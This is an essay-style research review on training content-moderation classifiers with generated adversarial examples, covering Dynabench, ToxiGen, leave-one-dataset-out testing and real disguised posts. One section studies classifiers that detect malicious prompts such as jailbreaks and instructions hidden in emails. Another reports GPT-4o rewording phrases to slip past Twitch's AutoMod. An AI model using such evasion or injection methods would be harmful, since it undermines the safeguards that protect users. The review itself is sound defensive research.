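| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
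| ICE on ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE on human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Only ICE, which imitates the human attacks, clearly helped on later rounds. It raised accuracy on round 2 by 10.9 points, with a standard error of 2.9. But the classifier had started no better than random guessing, which gets about a third of the three-answer questions right, so it ended about ten points above that level.

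The gain is still large compared with the gain from adding more human attacks. Adding more than 45,000 real attacks from round 2 raised accuracy on round 3 to 38.4%, while imitating only the attacks from round 1 raised it to about 40%. Imitating the attacks from both rounds raised it further, to 42.8%.

These gains came with lower scores on ordinary examples. The original classifier scored 90% on SNLI and 86% on MNLI, two standard collections. Training on the human attacks lowered these scores to 82% and 77%, and adding ICE's output lowered them to 75% and 66%. The second drop, of 7 and 11 points, is about as large as the gain on later attacks. A platform could hardly accept this, because ordinary posts vastly outnumber evasive ones.

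The poor result for TextFooler is less informative than it looks. Training on its output lowered accuracy to 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI, far worse than guessing, so something was badly wrong with the classifier in general. In the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on TextFooler lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Sinha and colleagues ended their direct imitation runs by training on generated examples alone. If they did the same with TextFooler, the classifier may have forgotten its ordinary task, as the reading model in the last section did after a final stage of training on tests alone. TextFooler's labels were also wrong about half the time. With a better training procedure, TextFooler might have proved useless or slightly useful against human attacks, but probably not this harmful.

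The results for hate speech, measured in AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), are much weaker. The generators imitated the attacks from round 2.

| Generated examples added | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ICE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

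The paper's abstract reports a rise from 0.76 to 0.84 on the imitated round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on a later one, but the two gains come from different methods. Direct imitation reached 0.84 but gained nothing on later rounds. ICE gained only 0.02 on each later round, about one standard error. On hate speech, the only one of the two tasks that resembles moderation, the experiment shows a clear gain against the attacks that the generator imitated and no reliable gain against later ones.

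Sinha and colleagues suggest that direct imitation failed partly because its training pairs matched each text with an edited version that had the opposite label. As a result, the generator often wrote harmless text when it should have written hateful text, or the reverse. Imitations may also have had little to add because the classifier had already learned most of what was useful for later rounds from the second round of human attacks, as the scores from Vidgen and colleagues suggest.

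### Predicting which generators will help

On ANLI, none of the three measures developers often use to choose a generator predicted which one would help: how often its output fools the classifier, how many of its labels are correct, and how closely its output resembles real attacks.

TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for ICE. Its output was also more similar to the round 2 attacks than direct imitation's was, according to an automatic measure of similarity between collections of text, yet TextFooler was the only one of the three that did harm. The researchers checked 100 examples from each generator and found that 78% of ICE's labels were correct, compared with 51% of TextFooler's and 39% of direct imitation's. Direct imitation still raised accuracy on round 3 by almost 11 points, even though 39%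 is barely better than choosing at random among the three possible labels.

Sinha and colleagues found this surprising and don't explain it. The measures may still be useful, since they compared only a handful of generators, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship, and TextFooler's collapse affects every comparison. But the results show that a generator can score well on the easy measures and still fail.

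The number of human attacks used to train the generator also mattered. The researchers trained the direct imitation generator on a sample of the first round's attacks, used it to produce 10,000 examples and retrained the classifier with them. With 100 or 200 attacks, accuracy on round 2 was about 28%, below the 32.5% without any generated examples. With 500 it was 30.8%, although accuracy on round 3 had begun to improve. With 1,024 it was 36.5%, and both later rounds showed clear gains. At least for this task and these models, a team would therefore need somewhere between 500 and 1,000 human attacks for the generated examples to help in both rounds.

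Adding more generated examples eventually reduced accuracy. Accuracy on round 2 rose from 31.6% with 1,000 examples to 39.1% with 850,000, then fell to 37.9% with 1.6 million. On the imitated round it fell further, from 48.2% to 43.9%, slightly below the accuracy with no generated examples. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper reports two different accuracies on round 2 for 10,000 generated examples based on all the human attacks, 39.1% in one place and 32.3% in another.

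### Fresh attacks on retrained models

Nobody made fresh attacks on the classifiers that Sinha and colleagues retrained, so people might have found new weaknesses in them just as quickly.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, tested models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage on fresh attacks. They trained a generator on 10,000 ordinary questions and 30,000 that people had written to fool earlier models, and used it to write 314,811 new questions. Six existing models answered each new question. The researchers kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer, and changed the answer if at least two models agreed on another.

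After the retraining, crowd workers were randomly assigned to attack one of four models and weren't told which. They earned $0.20 for each question and another $0.50 if the model got it wrong and an expert confirmed that the question was valid.

| Training data | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 20.7% |
| Ordinary questions and human attacks | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 314,811 generated questions | 8.8% |
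| The same, plus a further 1.5 million generated questions | 12.3% |

Training with the generated questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model, a much larger effect than training with human attacks alone. The same model had gained only 2.3 to 4.9 points on fixed sets of older human attacks, so a fixed test can underestimate a gain as well as overestimate it. Performance fell after another 1.5 million questions were added, similar to what Sinha and colleagues saw, although these extra questions also came from different passages.

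This is good evidence that imitating human attacks can help against new ones. But none of the four models was trained on an equal number of generated ordinary questions, so the gain may come partly from having more data. The method of checking labels by agreement between models would also be hard to use in moderation. Two models rarely pick the same wrong words from a passage by chance, but with only two labels, harmful and harmless, at least three of any six classifiers must agree, whether or not they are right.

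Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, ran new attacks on a classifier that is closer to moderation. It rejects the next sentence of a story if a character gets hurt. The researchers improved it in three stages. They first added 1,492 examples that contractors had written to fool it, then 12,514 paraphrases of such examples by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Finally, they added 4,904 examples that contractors had written with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. At each stage, they removed an equal number of ordinary examples to keep the amount of training data the same.

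Contractors then attacked all four versions, each working on a randomly chosen one each day without knowing which it was. With the tool, the average time they needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 minutes for the original version to 26 for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. Every version missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries in ordinary text. Every version also wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, a rate that a platform could never use, so the extra robustness didn't come from rejecting more text.

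The time per successful attack rose at every stage, including the one that added the GPT-3 paraphrases. But two of the three attack methods relied on people, and the doubling in time is the combined effect of all three methods. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining hadn't created many new weaknesses.

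People labelled all of the training examples, and their labels show that an attacker's intended label can be unreliable. They judged only 46% of the contractors' first set of examples to be injurious, even though the contractors were supposed to submit only examples that they thought were. The share was 21% for the GPT-3 paraphrases, which the researchers had kept only if they got past the classifier.

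### Human attacks compared with ordinary examples

If human attacks are poor training data for other content, good imitations of them will be too. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised study with 741 question writers to test whether human attacks are poor training data. Some wrote questions to fool a BERT model, others wrote questions to fool an ELECTRA model, and the rest wrote questions without a model. All saw passages from the same pool and received base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Those with a model to fool could earn another $0.15 for each success.

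The researchers then trained three kinds of model on equal numbers of questions from each group, ten times each. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on older sets of adversarial questions, by 6 to 10 points for RoBERTa. But they usually did worse on 12 other question-answering datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions, often by more than 10 points. The gap narrowed when the researchers added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones, which is closer to how augmentation works in moderation.

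Questions that fooled the model made worse training data than a random sample of all the questions people wrote while trying to fool it. On SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 60.0% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT. It scored 65.4% after training on a random sample of all the writers' attempts, and 66.4% after training on ordinary questions. One reason may be that the successful attempts overrepresented some kinds of questions and underrepresented others. For example, few of them asked about dates or people, because BERT was good at those questions. Many generators in moderation, including MTTM, also keep only the examples that fool the classifier. A developer could easily test whether adding some of the failed attempts works better.

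A single round of attacks may be too short a test. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, using only ten paragraphs as premises so that the model would improve quickly. One group of workers wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers. For the test, experts wrote about 1,000 examples without trying to fool any model.

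Training on ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a changing model was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. The model trained on attacks against an unchanging model came in between. The workers who faced a changing model had to keep finding new ideas, and their examples were more varied and more complex. These examples cost about twice as much each, but a few of them were more useful for training than many ordinary ones.

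The advantage disappeared on other datasets, where all three kinds of training gave similar accuracy. Both studies found that adversarial examples helped on tests close to the training data and gave little or no advantage elsewhere. Neither study involved moderation, but a platform faces the same question of whether the gains carry over, because its users' posts come from a different source than recruited attackers' texts. The results over 20 rounds also suggest that a generator should keep working against the latest classifier, since one that produces a single batch against an old version is more like the group with the unchanging model.

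### How paid attackers differ from real evaders

Paid attackers don't need to reach an audience, so the easiest way for them to earn a bonus is often to write something borderline. The contractors in the story experiment tended to do this, especially against the more robust classifiers. In the hate speech project, agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), when more of the hateful texts were subtle. Borderline texts are of little use to scammers, whose readers have to understand the offer. Training on such attacks may mostly teach a classifier how the annotators label borderline texts.

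A real evader can also reuse wording that works. Suppose a spammer takes 13 minutes to find wording that gets past the classifier, then posts it 1,000 times before the platform blocks it. The search takes less than a second per post. If retraining doubles the search time to 26 minutes, that rises to only about 1.6 seconds per post. The platform might reduce spam more by blocking copies sooner. An experiment that counts each new success once doesn't measure this reuse. Vidgen and colleagues even banned annotators from reusing a sentence with only the name of the group changed, because the classifier learned such templates too easily. The ban made the training data more varied but probably less like real traffic, where people repeat whatever works.

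People vary widely in their skill at fooling a classifier, and a small team can't represent the full range. When Vidgen and colleagues held out some annotators' texts from the second round, the classifier's performance dropped substantially, which means it had partly learned the other annotators' habits. In the story experiment, the researchers used the same tool as their contractors and found more blatant failures because they approached the task differently. Real evaders include many people who give up after one attempt and a few who are more persistent than any contractor. Professional red teams, which companies hire to test deployed systems, are closer to the persistent few.

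Paid attackers usually get better feedback than real evaders. They see the verdict on every attempt within seconds and risk nothing by failing. A real evader may learn only later that a post has disappeared, can't always tell whether a classifier or a person removed it, and may lose the account. With slower feedback, evaders probably try fewer disguises and copy each other more. A classifier that withstands recruited attackers may therefore do better against a typical evader than the experiment suggests, though not necessarily against a group that shares what it learns.

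The researchers also choose the topics. In the last hate speech round, they gave each annotator a particular group to write about, and the whole project covered only hate speech in English. The annotators looked for anything that the classifier got wrong, whereas evaders start with a message they want to post and disguise it. This difference affects what the annotators write. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), an earlier project on offensive language in conversations, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues found that attackers used less profanity than existing datasets contained and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world. Training on such texts should help a classifier detect veiled insults, but it provides few examples of respelt slurs or scam adverts hidden in images.

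Most of these attackers also wrote by hand, before capable language models were widely available. An evader today can ask a model for dozens of rewordings and post the ones that get through. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports that classifiers trained on human text often misjudge toxic text written by a language model. As more evaders use language models, real evasive posts may become more like generated examples, which could make training on those examples more useful. A team could test this by giving recruited attackers a current language model and a fixed message to convey, and counting only the versions that other people still understand.

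## Tests that hold out a whole data source

Researchers often shuffle the labelled posts they have collected, train a classifier on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. If the posts come from several sources, the classifier can do well on this test just by recognising the source. Suppose half of the posts come from a hate forum, where 90% break the policy, and half from a gardening forum, where 10% do. A classifier that relied only on which forum a post came from would be right about 90% of the test posts, but it would do no better than guessing on posts from a third forum.

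Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The tester trains the classifier on every dataset but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. In a study of augmentation, the tester should also keep the left-out dataset from the generator, whose examples could otherwise teach the classifier that dataset's quirks.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

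Fomin applied this test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content, attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails that the model reads. The 18 datasets contain 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Its input was the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it read the prompt.

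The classifier's AUROC was 0.996 with random splits, 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, and 0.912 when the tested dataset was left out of training. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one was therefore 0.4% with random splits and 8.8% on a left-out dataset. Between those two tests, AUROC fell by 8.4 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models. The four models had been within 0.003 of each other on random splits, so those scores were almost no help in predicting which model would do best on a new source.

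Performance on a new source also varied widely between datasets. On one mixed collection of attacks, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included the same source and 69.1% when they didn't. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset about software tools, while the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. False positives varied too. At the same threshold, the Llama classifier flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one held-out dataset of instructions and 17.4% of the emails in a held-out archive from the energy company Enron.

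Some of this gap arises because every prompt in 11 of the datasets has the same label, so a classifier can predict the label just by recognising the dataset. But the gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of labels, so single-label datasets can't explain all of it.

### Measuring shortcuts

To examine what the classifiers had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A linear classifier gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset $i$ in turn, which gave a new weight $w_j^{(-i)}$, and defined the feature's retention as

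$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset.

If features with a retention below 0.5 count as shortcuts, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and for Llama the share ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so a developer who checked only that would have taken them for good signs of an attack. Some of the features counted as shortcuts may really be good signs, though, because a feature that detects a type of attack found in only one dataset will lose its weight when that dataset is missing.

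The datasets were also easy to tell apart. A second classifier, trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies didn't close it. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the classifier so that its internal representation didn't reveal which dataset a prompt came from. The best remedy, switching off Gemma's 22 shortcut features, raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. The worst, removing the 16 directions in Llama's internal activity that best identified the dataset, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions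 had almost no effect, so the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. On individual datasets, the same remedy raised accuracy by as much as 21.4 points and lowered it by as much as 34.4.

Leaving out a single dataset can still be too easy a test if the others include a similar one. Two of the 18 datasets contain direct requests for harmful content. The classifier caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. For moderation, this suggests leaving out every dataset that contains a given evasion tactic, rather than just one.

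### From prompts to posts

People who write malicious prompts, like people who write evasive posts, rewrite whatever the filter blocks. But a malicious prompt has to work on a machine, while an evasive post has to make sense to human readers, so different disguises succeed. Datasets of abusive posts also usually contain both harmful and harmless examples, so the source is a less reliable clue to the label. Fomin didn't compare training with and without generated examples, so the experiment is evidence about how to test augmentation, not about whether it works.

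Classifiers of abusive posts show a similar but less consistent gap. Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, trained RoBERTa on 2,000 posts from one dataset and tested it on four. The datasets were Founta, a large collection of tweets; MDA, tweets about three political topics; OLID, offensive and harmless tweets with a companion test set called SOLID; and SBIC, posts from Twitter, Reddit and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

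When tested on SBIC, a classifier trained on SBIC scored 81.3 (macro F1, out of 100), while classifiers trained on the other datasets scored 56.8 to 63.3. When tested on Founta, a classifier trained on MDA scored 90.0, only a point below one trained on Founta itself. Across all 12 pairings, training on another source lowered the score by up to 24.5 points and raised it slightly in one case. Some of the largest losses may come from differences in what annotators counted as offensive rather than from shortcuts. Generated data cannot fix such a disagreement unless the generator follows the same policy as the test set.

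### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate the 274,186 statements in *ToxiGen*, which are about 13 minority groups. They prompted it for equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, and 98% of the results contain no slurs or swear words. To generate 14,174 of the statements, they used a search that favoured wording to which GPT-3 assigned high probability and which a hate speech classifier would misclassify.

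They then fine-tuned two existing classifiers on the generated statements and tested them on three human-written datasets and a checked sample of ToxiGen. One of the human-written sets, DynaHate, contains the texts that annotators wrote to fool a classifier in the Dynabench hate speech rounds. The table shows AUROC.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
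|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Scores rose on all three human-written sets, so some of the benefit carried over. But for HateBERT, the average gain on these sets was about a third of its gain on ToxiGen, and for RoBERTa it was about a sixth. The retrained RoBERTa classifier was nearly perfect on generated hate but barely better than guessing on DynaHate. Most annotators thought 90.5% of the generated statements were written by humans, so generated text can pass as human writing and still be a poor substitute for it in training.

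The test sources weren't completely separate from the training data, either. The hateful examples in the prompts came from Stormfront and Reddit, which supplied some of the posts in SBIC. Hartvigsen and colleagues also didn't train a control classifier on an equal number of human-written posts.

The steered statements most resemble evasive examples, but training on them gave no consistent advantage on human writing. With equal numbers of each, training on steered statements gave higher scores on ToxiGen than training on ordinary generated ones, by 0.05 for HateBERT and 0.02 for RoBERTa. On the three human-written sets, HateBERT averaged 0.60 with steered statements and 0.62 with ordinary ones, while RoBERTa averaged 0.62 and 0.60. Wrong labels may be one reason, because the classifiers were trained on labels taken from the prompts. Annotators judged only 40.3% of the steered statements from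 hateful prompts to be toxic, compared with 67.7% of the ordinary ones.

### A quarter of a million generated tweets

Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, used far more generated text and ran a proper leave-one-dataset-out test. For each of five hate speech datasets, which had 6,000 to 53,000 examples each, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the hateful posts and another on the harmless ones. They then ran the supposedly hateful output through a BERT classifier and discarded about two thirds of it because the predicted probability that it was hateful was too low. They trained classifiers on four datasets, with and without 240,000 generated examples, and tested them on the fifth.

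The paper reports average relative gains in F1 of 6.7% for RoBERTa, 10.5% for BERT and 31.7% for ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall. The table gives BERT's results on four of the datasets. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be estimated from its figures for precision, recall and the share of hateful posts.

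| Left-out dataset | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem (tweets) | 87.3 → 89.1 | 82% → 85% | 1% → 1% |
| Stormfront (forum posts) | 53.6 → 58.8 | 48% → 57% | 4% → 5% |
| Founta (tweets) | 50.7 → 55.7 | 42% → 51% | 3% → 4% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 52.8 → 65.9 | 44% → 93% | 14% → 60% |

The largest gain in F1, on SemEval, is the least convincing because the retrained BERT classifier flagged 60% of the harmless tweets. Its F1 was 65.9, but flagging every tweet would give 57.1, since 40% of the tweets in this dataset are hateful. ALBERT's F1 on the same dataset rose from 29.0 to 62.0, which accounts for most of its average gain, but its false positive rate rose from about 4% to 71%.

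The gains on Stormfront and Waseem look more real, since recall rose with little or no increase in false positives. RoBERTa's precision on Stormfront rose from 68.7% to 80.6% while its recall stayed about the same. On the fifth dataset, all three classifiers' scores without augmentation are identical to those from the paper's earlier test with training data from that same dataset. This is probably a copying error, so we can learn little from those results about performance on a new source.

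Adding human-written datasets helped more than adding generated text. On Founta, BERT scored 30.6 on average after training on one other dataset, 50.7 after training on all four, and 55.7 after adding the 240,000 generated examples. The best single dataset alone gave 45.3, so some of the gain from using all four came from including that one.

Wullach and colleagues also tested on posts from the same source as the original training posts. Adding 10,000 examples from a generator fine-tuned on that source raised BERT's F1 by 8.1%, while adding about 80,000 human-written examples from the other datasets raised it by 7.0%. The comparison favours the generated examples, because half of them were hateful while most of the human-written ones were harmless. Still, it suggests that examples from a generator fine-tuned on a platform's own posts can help more than human-written posts from other platforms.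 A team that already has a few thousand real evasive posts from its own platform might therefore gain more from a generator than these cross-dataset tests suggest.

### When repeating the real posts works as well

Casula and Tonelli also generated posts with GPT-2 but reached a much less favourable conclusion. They started with 500 or 2,000 real posts from a single dataset, added 2,000 generated ones, and tried four ways of telling GPT-2 which label to write for. As a control, they repeated randomly chosen real posts instead of adding generated ones. The table shows RoBERTa's macro F1 on another dataset, averaged over ten runs. For generated posts, it gives the range over the versions of the method.

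| Trained on, tested on | Real posts | No additions | Repeated posts | Generated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA, Founta | 500 | 80.5 | 88.2 | 85.9–87.2 |
| SBIC, Founta | 500 | 64.6 | 70.0 | 66.3–68.7 |
| OLID, SBIC | 500 | 58.5 | 63.7 | 61.0–63.1 |
| Founta, MDA | 500 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 66.0–68.8 |
| MDA, Founta | 2,000 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 89.3–90.0 |
| SBIC, Founta | 2,000 | 73.7 | 72.2 | 72.4–73.5 |
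| OLID, SBIC | 2,000 | 63.3 | 63.7 | 63.4–64.4 |
| Founta, MDA | 2,000 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 63.3–65.0 |

With 500 real posts, adding generated posts often helped, but in at least half of the 12 cross-dataset pairings, repeating the real posts helped more than any version of the generated data. With 2,000 real posts, neither method made much difference. Without the repeated posts as a control, the gain from 80.5 to 87.2 in the first row would have looked like good evidence for the generator. *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024) reports a similar pattern for BERT, whose score in the same test rose from 71.6 to at most 79.8 with generated posts and to 82.3 with repeated ones.

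Adding either generated or repeated posts also changed the kinds of mistakes the classifiers made. On HateCheck, the collection of hand-written tests, classifiers that started from 500 posts got better at catching hate that contained slurs or profanity, but worse at passing harmless uses of the same words, such as slurs that a group has reclaimed. A classifier that relies more on individual words is easy to evade, because respelling or replacing the word may be enough.

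### Why the results disagree

Wullach and colleagues added over a hundred times as many examples as Casula and Tonelli, and drew on four source datasets instead of one. More varied text may help more. But the two experiments also handled label balance differently, and I suspect that matters at least as much.

 

In the SemEval test, the four human-written sources were about 13% hateful. Adding 240,000 examples, half of them hateful, raised that share to about 40%. A classifier trained on a larger share of hateful posts tends to flag more posts, which is consistent with the jump in false positives. Casula and Tonelli kept the labels balanced throughout, so their additions couldn't change the hateful share, and most of the gain disappeared.

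The same explanation can't apply to the ToxiGen experiment, because it reports AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Its classifiers initially performed close to chance on subtle hate without slurs, which their earlier training had hardly covered, so they had a lot of room to improve. Generated examples seem most likely to help when they cover something missing from the original training data.

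### Newer generators

Later experiments with more capable language models have also had mixed results. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) asked Llama 2 to reword real posts, then trained RoBERTa on the reworded posts alone. On new posts from the same source, this classifier did about as well as one trained on the originals. When they trained on one dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, and tested on another, MDA, F1 for abusive posts rose from 26.0 with the original posts to 42.3 with the reworded ones. When they trained on MDA and tested on Measuring Hate Speech, rewording raised F1 by less than two points. On HateCheck, the classifier trained on reworded MDA posts did worse than the one trained on the originals.

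Casula and colleagues suggest that rewording removes expressions peculiar to the source. If so, this is a rare case of a generator removing shortcuts instead of adding them. But they also trained a classifier on the original posts and discarded every rewritten post that it put in a different category from the original. This filtering could have removed confusing or wrongly labelled examples, and they didn't test whether filtering the original posts in the same way would have helped as much.

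The benefit also depends on which group the hate targets. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports gains of more than 10% in F1 for hate based on origin, religion and disability. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, Casula and Tonelli (2025) also found large differences between groups, and that simpler augmentation methods can work better than state-of-the-art language models.

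### Synthetic and human-written test sets

Generated datasets are also used as tests, so it matters whether a system's score on them predicts its score on human writing. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat moderation tool on the streaming platform Twitch, on both generated and human-written messages. They sent over 107,000 messages to streams that nobody else could see, with AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

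| Dataset | Who wrote it | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media users | 19% | 9% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter users | 6% | 3% |
| DynaHate | Annotators trying to fool a classifier | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |

AutoMod's performance depended more on whether the hate was explicit than on whether people or a machine wrote the messages. It did almost equally badly on ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which both consist mostly of hate without slurs. Its recall was highest on DynaHate, but it flagged harmless messages there just as often as hateful ones, and about 73% of the harmless messages it flagged contained profanity. When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them.

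ToxiGen's score therefore predicted performance well on one human-written dataset but poorly on another. Results from a single system, however, can't show whether synthetic tests rank different systems correctly. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, although they mainly aimed to make generated abuse more lifelike. They had language models comment on real Reddit threads using invented user profiles, which included interests, habits and a strategy for causing trouble. The table compares the share of harmful comments that each of four detectors caught in two existing datasets, CADD (abuse) and ELF-HP (trolling), with the share it caught in generated comments based on similar categories.

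| Detector | CADD | Generated abuse | ELF-HP | Generated trolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.2% | 65.6% | 48.6% | 19.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.4% | 37.2% | 30.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 50.3% | 20.8% | 21.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 43.8% | 0.8% | 13.9% | 10.2% |

The detectors ranked in nearly the same order on the generated comments as on the existing datasets, but scored much lower on the generated ones. Four detectors are too few to establish a pattern. The comparison also has no false positive rates, so the order may only reflect how readily each detector flags any comment.

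Lee and colleagues treat the low scores as a sign that their comments make a harder test. The profiles did make the comments more varied, and when five annotators checked 100 comments, half of them harmless, their majority vote was correct for 96%. But a comment can be varied, harmful and hard to detect without resembling what people post. The researchers also took the trolling strategies from a fixed list, which they acknowledge may miss new ones. They did not train a detector on the comments, so it remains unknown whether the added variety would help one catch human-written abuse.

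### How much evasion another dataset contains

A human-written dataset from another source is a harder test than the generator's own output, but it may contain very little evasion. People on a forum that welcomes hate have no reason to disguise it. The MTTM paper found that about 8% of the toxic messages in the four collections it examined were deliberately disguised.

At that rate, a test set with 1,000 violating posts would contain 80 disguised ones. If augmentation raised recall on those from 40% to 60% and changed nothing else, overall recall would rise by only 1.6 points. It would rise by slightly more if recall improved by two points on the undisguised posts and not at all on the disguised ones, so a small rise in overall recall doesn't show whether the classifier got better at catching disguised posts.

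DynaHate is the closest to evasion of the human-written sets in these experiments. Training on ToxiGen helped one classifier on it far more than the other. The Twitch audit tested disguises directly, but GPT-4o had made them. Its small changes to 50 sensitive phrases cut AutoMod's recall from 100% to as little as 4%. Testers could label the disguised posts in an existing dataset and report recall on them separately, though with only 80 such posts the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. Datasets gathered from people actually evading moderation can supply many more disguised posts.

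## Tests on content that real users disguised

Common datasets of toxic comments contain few deliberate disguises because the writers had no filter to evade. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos make this point in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2020) about the Wikipedia comments and tweets they used, and they generated their own disguises for training and testing. Researchers who want real disguises have to search public posts, collect posts that users report or get access to a platform's moderation records. Each method misses some kinds of evasion, which can change how much augmentation appears to help.

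### How researchers find disguised posts

Public posts are the easiest to get. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) downloaded about 4 million images from two Chinese sites, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblog Sina Weibo, to find pornographic adverts distorted to get past image moderation. Their software discarded images without text or a QR code, since an advert needs contact details. It then found the people in each image and checked each person separately, because an advertiser who distorts the whole image loses the viewer's interest. Finally, it ran four existing detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and kept the images that at least one of them missed. This left just over 4,000 images, about one in a thousand.

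Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors. That overstates how often distorted images evade detection in general, because the search dropped every image that all four detectors caught. If it dropped 4,000 such images, the true share would be about 18%. The collection also lacks images that the sites had already removed and images that the researchers' own software didn't recognise, which may include the best disguised ones.

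The adverts look very different from the attacks in academic image experiments. Advertisers could add obvious noise and blur, since viewers only had to see what was on offer. Advertisers also repeated themselves, and one campaign accounted for 1,325 images, about a third of the total. A random split would therefore put images from that campaign in both the training and test sets.

Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms and that users later reported. A post gets reported only if somebody sees it, understands it and objects to it. People looking for a gambling site have little reason to report an advert for one, and members of a group have little reason to report posts in their own slang. The researchers also used a language model to select posts that looked disguised, which may have removed posts whose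 disguises it couldn't detect. They then limited each group of similar posts to 25 and took about 1,000 posts from each of five categories. These limits stop a few common tactics from dominating the set, so average recall on it doesn't measure recall on real evasive traffic.

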